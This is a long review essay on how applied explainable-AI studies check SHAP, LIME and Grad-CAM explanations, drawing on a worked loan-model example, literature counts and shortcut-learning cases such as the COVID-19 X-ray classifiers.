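# How applied explainable AI studies validate their explanations, and the missing quantitative measures

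## What explanation methods produce and what can be tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of predictive models understandable to people. Some models, such as a short list of rules or a scoring sheet, are easy for anyone to follow. But the models used to read scans or score loans are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which nobody can follow by reading their parameters. For such models, researchers compute a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. A coloured picture can look like such a presentation and still misrepresent the model.

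An applied XAI study uses an existing explanation method on a model built for a particular task, rather than proposing a new one. The review *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) used the same distinction to screen 664 journal articles from 2021 to early 2024 and kept 512. Health was the largest field, SHAP and LIME were the most common explanation methods, and most studies supported their explanations with chosen examples or expert opinion.

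In a typical applied study, *Brain Tumor Classification and Segmentation in MR Images*, Alkharaan, Alobaidi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort MRI slices into three tumour types and "no tumor". It classified 997 of 1,000 held-out slices correctly. They then ran Grad-CAM, which colours the image regions that raised a class's score, on representative, correctly classified slices from the four classes. The colour was concentrated around the abnormal region in the tumour slices and was faint and diffuse in the tumour-free slice. They took this to suggest that the network had learned tumour-related patterns and was not relying solely on irrelevant background.

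The accuracy figure rests on 1,000 cases. The claim about what the network looks at rests on a few pictures and the reader's eye. A number was within reach, too: the same dataset includes expert-reviewed tumour outlines for 4,793 slices, which the study used to train and score a separate model for drawing tumour boundaries, but it gives no score for how well the heatmaps match them. (Even a good match would have shown only that the heatmaps sit on the tumour, which is not quite the same as showing that the network relied on it.)

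### How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM work

All three methods produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the model's output. When the input is an image, the numbers form a heatmap called a saliency map.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint cost among players. Here the players are the inputs. Put them in some order, add them one at a time, and write down how much the output moves as each arrives. Then do this for every possible order and average. In symbols, with $N$ the set of inputs and $v(S)$ the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, input $i$ receives

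$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the output with all inputs present and the output with none. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that assign each input a number and add these numbers up, only the Shapley values satisfy all three of these properties: the values sum correctly, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when its contribution grows.

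The proof does not specify $v$. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to define what "absent" means. They can substitute a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average, or average the model's output over values drawn from the data. They can also average only over values that fit the inputs still present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, but they also offer approximations that treat the inputs as independent. Exact calculation also requires every subset of the inputs, so the software estimates the result for all but small models.

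*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the case, made by dropping words from a text or greying out patches of an image. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results, using only a few inputs and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. The explanation is meant to be faithful to the original model only near the case in question, a property Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. They note that if the original model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Lundberg and Lee later showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values with a particular set of weights, but generally not with the original ones.

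*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It takes the last such stack and computes how sensitive a class's score is to each cell of each grid. The average sensitivity across a grid becomes that grid's weight. The method then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. For the networks in the paper, the resulting map was 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth maps in published figures come from enlarging a coarse grid.

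Each method's explanation depends on its settings, such as how SHAP represents an absent feature, how LIME weights perturbed copies of the input, and which layer Grad-CAM uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods in one notation and conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions. They want studies to report those assumptions along with the heatmap or ranking.

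### A loan model with a known answer

A toy model makes it possible to see what an attribution gets right. Suppose a lender computes a refusal score

$$f = 0.2 + 0.4D + 0.2P + 0.2DP$$

where $D$ is 1 for an applicant with high debt and $P$ is 1 for an applicant from a certain postcode. The lender also records $J$, which is 1 for short employment, but the model ignores it. An applicant with all three equal to 1 scores 1.0. With reference values of 0 for everything, the score is 0.2, so there is 0.8 to share out.

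Three inputs have six orderings. In the three where debt arrives before postcode, debt adds 0.4 and postcode then adds 0.4, because the combined term applies once both are present. In the three where postcode arrives first, postcode adds 0.2 and debt adds 0.6. Employment adds 0 in every ordering. The average contributions are 0.5 for debt, 0.3 for postcode and 0 for employment.

A loan officer might prefer a different explanation, which assigns 0.5 to debt, 0.3 to employment and 0 to postcode. It is false, because the model does not use employment. But it resembles ordinary lending practice and avoids an awkward conversation about where the applicant lives. Its values also add up to 0.8, as those of the true explanation do, so checking the sum will not reveal the error.

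| Explanation for the same applicant | Debt | Postcode | Employment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all reference values 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values, reference postcode 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values averaged over matching applicants | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| The false explanation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The two middle rows show how much the credit each input gets depends on what it means for an input to be absent. If the lender compares the applicant with someone from the same postcode, postcode gets zero credit. The arithmetic is correct, but the two applicants don't differ in postcode, so the comparison can't measure its effect. The third row uses the version that averages over applicants who match on the inputs present. For this row, we assume that a fifth of applicants have high debt, that a quarter live in the postcode regardless of debt,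 and that short employment occurs in all applicants with high debt and in no others. Employment then gets as much credit as debt, because knowing it tells you just as much about the likely score.

The same effect occurs with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten variables. The matching version of the Shapley value gave the seven unused variables non-zero shares, while the fixed-reference version gave them zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports a mortality model in which body mass index ranked as highly important. The model did not explicitly use body mass index, but it was correlated with inputs that mattered, such as arm circumference. Such numbers arguably describe which facts about a person carry information about the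 score, but they are a poor answer for an officer who wants to know what the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that in a fairness audit they could lead people to suspect a model of using a variable it does not use.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness, also called "fidelity" or "correctness", is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The Shapley values with zero references are faithful to the loan model, but an officer may find them odd. The false explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case when somebody has to act on the explanation. Their example is a judge who believes such an explanation of a reoffending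 prediction.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Even the correct values leave out part of the model's behaviour, because three numbers cannot express the combined effect of debt and postcode. A reader who subtracts the postcode's 0.3 would expect the same applicant from elsewhere to score 0.7, but the model gives 0.6. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation of a complex model to deviate from it somewhere, and they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is instead of a yes-or-no judgment. Such measures do not yet agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different working definitions rank the same pair of explanations differently, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

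A third property, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves what a person does with the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, presents a framework for medical devices that treats usefulness separately from plausibility and fidelity. It suggests having users perform the task with and without the explanation to see whether they do it better or faster with it. For the lender, usefulness depends on the officer's task. The Shapley values help the officer catch refusals based on postcode, while the false explanation hides the problem. Neither explanation necessarily helps the officer decide which applicants will repay.

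An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The example is contrived, but it shows that better user decisions don't prove an explanation is faithful.

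The two most common kinds of support for an explanation are anecdotal evidence and expert review. Anecdotal evidence is a few chosen examples that look right, like the brain-scan heatmaps. In expert review, specialists judge whether explanations make sense, as when a lender asks its senior officers whether the listed reasons sound like good ones. Both provide direct evidence about plausibility, but they provide evidence about faithfulness only if the model's reasons resemble the expert's, which is usually in doubt.

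Suppose the officer sees "postcode 0.3" and objects. The lender may have the model above, in which case the explanation is right and the model is objectionable. Or the lender may have a different model, $g = 0.2 + 0.5D + 0.3J$, which ignores postcode, and a faulty explanation method that has put employment's share in the postcode row. Both models give this applicant a score of 1.0, and the officer sees the same three numbers in either case. The officer cannot tell the two cases apart from those numbers, but changing the postcode and running the model again would distinguish them. Nauta and colleagues point out that an unreasonable-looking explanation may reflect an error in the model or in the explanation method, and that visual inspection cannot separate the two. Inspection cannot confirm a reasonable-looking explanation either, because the false explanation of $f$ is identical to the correct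 explanation of $g$.

Lago and colleagues give the medical example of a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of a scan. This heatmap would score badly against a tumour outline, but if the classifier really does use that text to tell sick from healthy patients, the heatmap is faithful and reveals a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host". A separate count makes that explanation believable, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

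Running the model again only partly solves the problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the model from errors in the attribution method and effects of the artificial inputs that the test creates. A photograph with its most important pixels scrambled is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. The loan model avoids this difficulty only because its formula is known.

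### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts perform the real task or part of it. For example, loan officers would decide actual files, and the researcher would measure whether they catch more errors or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. An officer who only approves of an explanation has not used it to perform a task, so this kind of expert review is not application-grounded, even though it involves experts.

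Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, which makes it cheaper and allows more participants. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations, which mostly measures how plausible they find them. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For example, people given the false loan explanation and an applicant with high debt, the postcode and long employment should predict 0.7, but the model returns 1.0. In a third design, people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

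Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead computes a stand-in for quality, such as how short the explanation is or how the model's output changes when the inputs the explanation ranks highest are altered. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best when experiments with people have already validated that kind of model or explanation. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. They say it is an open problem which stand-ins predict success in which real applications.

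## How applied studies check their explanations

In the two broadest counts, most applied XAI studies published explanations without checking them. Reviewers make such counts by reading many papers and recording how each one checked its explanations, if it did. The share of studies with no check ranges from about half to more than four fifths. Much of that spread comes from which papers the reviewers chose and what they counted as a check, so each figure should be reported with its definition.

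### Counts across all fields

The largest sample of applied studies is the 512 journal articles in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*. More than 58% of them applied an explanation method and did not evaluate its output. About 20% offered anecdotal evidence, 8% asked domain experts to assess the explanations, and 19% used some quantitative metric. (The figures add up to 105%, presumably because some articles did two of these things.)

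According to the review's abstract, most of these studies relied on examples or expert opinion, but the review's own counts contradict this. Examples and expert opinion together account for at most 28% of the articles, and about twice as many articles did not evaluate their explanations at all. At best, the abstract describes the minority that did some evaluation. The difference matters because a chosen example at least gives readers an argument to dispute, while a SHAP chart presented without any evaluation does not.

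Articles with "anecdotal" validation are hard to separate from those with none. Almost any article that uses Grad-CAM prints some heatmaps, and a reviewer has to decide whether they are meant as evidence that the method works or simply as results. Two reviewers divided the 512 articles between them and discussed the ambiguous ones, so a different pair might have classified some articles differently. The 19% of articles with a metric are easier to identify, but their tests vary widely. One of these studies measured how well participants found bugs with the help of an explanation process, which tests usefulness rather than faithfulness. The sample may also make the field look better than it is, because the review kept only articles that met at least seven of ten quality criteria.

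Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, looked only at papers that describe their model as explainable or interpretable. They searched for application papers from 2016 to 2022 that cite SHAP or LIME, dropped those without open access, and were left with 187 that had used a post hoc method. Of these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations, even though the review counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on their quality, including a case study, as an evaluation.

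Of the 187 papers, 49 proposed a new explanation method, so they are not applied XAI studies in the sense used here. Among the other 138 papers, 119 (86%) did not evaluate their explanations. The share was 90% among the 102 papers that used only SHAP. These figures rest on one person's reading of the papers, and the open-access rule excluded 201 of the 487 papers the search found.

*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* reports no evaluation in 58% of papers and anecdotal evidence in another 20%. Together these make 78%, close to the 81% in the other review. The two reviews may have covered much the same practice and differed over whether a few pictures count as an evaluation, so the figures don't establish that papers which advertise their explainability check it less than others do.

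### Cancer scans, dental images and speech

Reviews of single medical fields describe these checks in more detail. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, of which 178 (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. Another 104 relied on experts or users, usually asking clinicians whether the explanations fitted their own diagnostic reasoning. Eight compared the explanations with established clinical or biological knowledge, 74 combined several approaches, and ten used quantitative metrics.

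Fotopoulos and colleagues note that those metrics mostly assessed the predictions rather than the explanations. A common one was the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model separates two classes, such as malignant and benign. Replacing every heatmap with a random picture would not change a study's AUC.

The count of ten studies with quantitative measures is arguably too low, because most of the 74 studies that combined approaches paired expert feedback with such a measure. Including all 74 gives an upper limit of 84 studies, or 23%, that calculated anything. The number that calculated something about the explanation itself must be smaller.

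The 48% with no validation may be lower than the 81% partly because the review left out studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, which are probably the least likely to check anything. The review also counted some usability assessments as validation, although the studies themselves had not described them that way. Fotopoulos and colleagues report validation in over 70% of ultrasound and mammography studies but under 45% of CT and MRI studies. These percentages don't fit the number of studies they list for each kind of scan (72.2% of 63 ultrasound studies would be 45.5 studies), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

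Other researchers can rarely run the missing tests. Only 65 of the 371 studies shared their code, and without the trained model nobody else can check whether a published heatmap reflects what the model used.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and looked specifically for tests of faithfulness, but found none. In 56 of the studies, researchers checked whether the heatmap highlighted the right place or made anatomical sense, mostly by eye. When the reviewers assigned each study one main type of evaluation, 27 had only a qualitative assessment, 12 had expert review, eight had some quantitative analysis, and six compared the highlighted region with one that an expert had marked. All of these except perhaps the quantitative analyses assess plausibility. One study measured clinicians' trust in the explanations,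 and three assessed usability.

Al-Hammad and colleagues found no formal tests of faithfulness in the dental studies, partly because they defined such tests strictly. Two of the studies used ablation, which means removing a component or an input and seeing what changes, and the eight quantitative analyses included measurements of how the highlighted areas were distributed. The reviewers counted none of these as formal tests. A more lenient reviewer might have accepted a few, but only a very lenient one would conclude that studies normally tested faithfulness.

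*A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* (Shankar, Goh and colleagues, 2025) found only 13 studies of explainable models that try to detect Alzheimer's disease and milder impairment from speech. Five formally evaluated the explanations by technical means, and one of these evaluated faithfulness. Three studies measured whether the same speech features stayed important when the model was trained on different portions of the data, though an explanation can pass that test and still be consistently wrong. Three studies used expert review and three ran user studies.

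The number of studies counted as assessing their explanations also depends on the definition used. Four of the speech studies removed features to validate their results, which can come close to a faithfulness test, depending on how it is done, but the review lists them separately. Another part of the review counts four studies that formally assessed their explanations instead of five, apparently because the criteria there included usefulness and user satisfaction. With only 13 studies, that difference lowers the share from 38% to 31%.

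### Finance, security and industry

Few comparable counts exist outside medicine. *Applications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Finance* screened 2,022 articles and sorted the 60 relevant ones by explanation method and goal, but not by how each article checked its explanations. The percentages in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* include finance, cybersecurity and manufacturing, but they combine all fields.

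The examples cited in this review show that studies outside medicine also skip the check. Articles with no evaluation include one on detecting computer network intrusions and one on asset pricing. An article on decision-making in banking used anecdotal evidence, one on steelmaking used expert review, and articles on credit card fraud and wind turbine faults used metrics. These examples are too few to show whether researchers at banks check their explanations more or less often than researchers at hospitals.

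### What the reviewers were willing to count

| Review | Sample | What counted as a check | Studies without one | Studies that tested faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* | 512 applied articles, all fields | Chosen examples, expert review or a metric | Over 58% | No separate count |
| Mainali and Weber | 187 papers citing SHAP or LIME | Any experiment on explanation quality, including a case study | 81% | No separate count for all papers |
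| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer imaging studies | Expert or user feedback, metrics, or agreement with clinical knowledge | 48% | No separate count |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 dental imaging studies | Any assessment, including a look at the heatmaps | None | 0 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 13 speech studies | Formal technical evaluation | 8 of 13 | 1 |

The brain tumour study by Alkharaan and colleagues shows a handful of Grad-CAM heatmaps. The all-fields review would probably count these as anecdotal evidence, and the dental reviewers would have called them a qualitative assessment. Fotopoulos and colleagues have no category for chosen examples, so they would probably have recorded no validation. The same study could therefore raise the share of "evaluated" studies in one review and lower it in another.

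For this reason, averaging the percentages or reading a trend into them would be a mistake. The 48% unchecked in a 2026 review is not necessarily an improvement on the 81% in a 2023 review. The figures also depend on whether a study can count in more than one category. Al-Hammad and colleagues count 12 studies with expert review when each study gets one main type of evaluation, but 28 when a study can have several. Comparing either figure with the 8% in the all-fields review requires knowing which counting method produced that 8%.

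The counts agree more closely on how rarely studies test whether an explanation matches the model. Two reviews looked for such tests and found them in one of 74 studies combined. Both reviews cover small medical fields, so the rate could be higher elsewhere. The all-fields review found a metric in 19% of articles, but this doesn't estimate how many ran such tests, because a metric can instead measure usefulness, stability or even predictive accuracy.

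### Papers that propose explanation methods

Researchers who develop explanation methods test them much more often than researchers who apply them. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced a method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 58% evaluated the method quantitatively and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence. User studies appeared in 22% of the papers, but fewer than a quarter of those studies (about 5% of all papers) involved domain experts.

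The share of papers with quantitative evaluation is three times as high among the method papers reviewed by Nauta and colleagues as among the applied studies in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)*, although the latter review describes its numbers as in line with theirs. Citing the "one in three" from Nauta and colleagues as a fact about applied studies therefore makes those studies look considerably better than they are.

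However, the method papers' advantage is smaller than it looks from the 58% figure. Nauta and colleagues sort evaluations by twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 papers measured only one of them, most often coherence, their term for plausibility. A typical coherence test compares a heatmap with a region that people have marked as the right answer. Correctness, their term for faithfulness, was the third most common property.

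Over those years, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues cite two older counts that found evaluation in far fewer papers, 5% in one and 21% in the other, but they caution that their choice of conferences may explain part of the difference.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has produced methods faster than it has settled what they are for. In a newer count, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, 11% claimed a user study, and 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution.

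The language model recorded whether a paper claimed to have tested faithfulness, not whether the test was any good. Moshkovitz and colleagues compared 25 of the model's answers with their own and found 88% agreement, which is reassuring about its answers overall. But 25 answers spread over 20 questions provide very little evidence about the accuracy of the 56% figure.

The share of papers with user studies was 22% in the older count and 11% in the newer one, but a difference in venues could explain the gap. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from the 2025 meetings of a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference, the share was 19 to 20% at both. Nauta and colleagues had included earlier meetings of both conferences among their twelve venues.

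Mainali and Weber provide the cleanest comparison between papers that propose new methods and papers that use existing ones, because the same person applied the same definition to both. Of the 49 papers that proposed a new method, 16 (33%) evaluated their explanations, compared with 19 (14%) of the 138 that used existing methods. The gap is smaller than the one between 58% and 19%, but it is in the same direction.

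### The claim that fewer than 1% test with people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 128 papers that had evaluated an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI in its search results. The team searched the Scopus database with the help of a professional librarian, then filtered the results for words that suggest tests with people, which left 253 papers. They read these, set 16 aside as off topic, and found the 128 among the remaining 237.

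This is probably a considerable undercount, because the filter searched only titles and abstracts and required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list doesn't include "study", so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 40 nurses" would fail the filter unless it also contained one of the other phrases. So would an abstract in which "radiologists rated the heatmaps", or any paper that describes its user test only in the main text. The calculation counts all 18,001 papers that failed the filter as having no test with people, although nobody read them to check.

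Other counts support the suspicion. Reviewers who examined the papers themselves found user studies in 11 to 22% of method papers, and in three of the 13 speech studies. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which 17 had no user testing, so eight presumably had some. They acknowledge that their search criteria are imprecise but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. That's a fair point about the field, but an error that large would also make their title wrong.

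The safest reading is that 0.7% is a minimum. Suh and colleagues' findings on the 237 papers they read are more solid. All 237 had words about human testing or feedback in the title or abstract, but 109 (46%) didn't evaluate their explanations with people. Of those 109, some had used human data to train the model or had compared explanations with labels that people had provided earlier. Others proposed an evaluation framework but hadn't tested it with anyone.

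### Why authors skip the check

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanation methods, about 70% of them academics, and asked each about a recent project. When asked why they had chosen their method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Respondents could give more than one reason.

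Explanation methods can be easy to run but hard to check. Fifteen of the 34 authors said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. These were the two most common difficulties. Nine had been unsure how to set the method's parameters. As the loan model showed, one such setting can change which input gets the credit, so an author who is unsure of the settings can't be sure of the ranking either.

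Nauta and colleagues catalogued nearly thirty kinds of quantitative test, including six for faithfulness, but there is no agreement on which to use for a SHAP ranking. Six of the 13 speech studies reported a lack of standard metrics, and five mentioned the difficulty of validating whether an explanation was correct. By contrast, almost any classifier has a standard accuracy figure, which the training software usually computes.

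The survey also asked how people had judged whether their explanations were correct:

| Answer | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 |
| Did not evaluate them, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
| Conducted a user study | 4 |
| Did not evaluate them and was not sure | 3 |

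The five who trusted explanations that matched their expectations would probably have trusted the false explanation of the loan model too.

At most eight of the 34 survey respondents did no evaluation, a much smaller share than the 58% of applied articles that reported none. People who answer a survey about explainability probably care about it more than most, but some may also have made informal checks that they didn't publish. Someone who compares a SHAP ranking with what the textbooks say and finds nothing odd can truthfully tick the first answer in the table without mentioning the comparison in the article. The literature counts include only what authors wrote down, so they may overstate how often authors skipped checking. They are probably a better measure of how often articles give readers any evidence for judging the explanations.

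Incentives also seem to matter. Someone who proposes a new explanation method has to persuade reviewers that it is better than existing ones, which takes some kind of score. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 74% of the conference papers claimed to compare their work with existing methods. An applied study usually has to show that its model predicts well, and the explanation comes afterwards as what *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* calls "a sort of add-on". A study with one model and one explanation method has nothing to rank and no obvious need for a score.

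If this is right, applied authors should evaluate explanations more often when they use several explanation methods and have to choose between them. The figures from Mainali and Weber fit that prediction. Six of the 19 papers that combined existing methods (32%) evaluated the explanations, compared with 13 of the 119 that used only SHAP or only LIME (11%). The numbers are small, and authors who use more than one method may be more careful in general, so this is only suggestive.

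Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, from what they describe as anecdotal evidence, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slower and more expensive than computed scores. Suh and colleagues found that some authors saw no need to test their explanations with people. Some argued that their system was explainable by design, while others implied or stated that an explanation was obviously intuitive because it was short or written in ordinary language.

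Finally, most users of these methods are satisfied with them. In the survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately with their goals, although 15 did not know how to check whether the explanations were good. Only three listed regulatory compliance among their goals. Authors who find the explanations helpful and don't expect a reviewer or regulator to ask for a test have little reason to spend weeks on one that might show the explanations are wrong.

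## The view that examples and expert judgement are adequate evidence

Researchers have good reason to support an explanation with examples or expert opinion, because a specialist's knowledge is often the only outside check available. A hospital dataset may record who had a tumour, but not which pixels a network used. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) calls trusted domain experts "a uniquely critical reality check". *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* (Triqui and Kaid-Slimane, 2026), an applied study of mammograms, describes its radiologists' review of 100 heatmaps as "valuable qualitative validation".

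Experts are often also the people who will use the explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) recruited two visualisation experts and one meteorological data expert to evaluate a tool that explains predictions from weather data, because the tool was designed for such people. A good score on a metric won't help intended users who can't follow the explanation.

There is also no agreed metric that could replace the experts. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that a young field should treat its metrics with suspicion. They describe papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to a property of interest, and then measure it rigorously without establishing that it tracks the property. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science" and include an example from their own work. They had changed a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler features, and the summary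 statistics looked promising until they inspected the features. Olah and Jermyn are writing about reverse-engineering neural networks, but their argument also applies to SHAP charts in medical journals.

Defenders can also point to real faults that people found by looking at explanations. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a single test image can, in the extreme case, be enough to find a fault. Three well-known cases support this claim to different degrees.

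### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules produced one stating that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

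Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to treat as outpatients could have denied asthmatics the care that had kept them alive. The team rejected the neural networks as too risky and chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but which they could correct by changing one weight.

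About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on records from the project. It adds up one curve for each patient feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so anyone can plot what it has learned. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original team hadn't noticed. The heart rate curve looked so odd that the researchers checked the data and found no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had coded all normal rates as zero.

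Inspecting the rule-based system was enough to establish what it had learned, because the rule was part of the model, not a post hoc explanation that could have been unfaithful. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They write that it "certainly" had, and Caruana later wrote "pretty sure", but they could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in some patients' records and running the network again. The inference is probably right, since several other models learned the pattern from the same kind of data. Still, the case supports having experts read transparent models much more than it supports relying on their approval of a heatmap.

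### The horse classifier that read a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a public collection of photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%. The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the model's output back through its layers and assigns each pixel a share of that output. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed for almost a decade that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

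The heatmap suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and the researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier called it a horse.

The same paper describes a fault that inspection missed. The neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that the software added at the borders to make images square. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. They found it only after an algorithm grouped the heatmaps by similarity, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

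Lapuschkin and colleagues named such models after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that a commission of experts apparently verified the horse's ability. Oskar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was reading cues in their posture.

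### The COVID-19 models that used shortcuts

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks using the same approach as several recent papers. They combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources to predict whether an X-ray came from a COVID-19 patient. The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain.

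Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted arrows, image edges, or laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. An author who wanted reassuring examples could have printed only the maps that highlighted the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into convincing X-rays with it, and the reverse. These networks often added or removed laterality markers, so the markers evidently helped to tell the two sources apart.

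Neither result proved that the original classifiers used the markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative X-rays lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the output significantly less. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the classifiers used the patient's position. Here too, an experiment on the model provided the confirmation, and it was the best controlled of the three.

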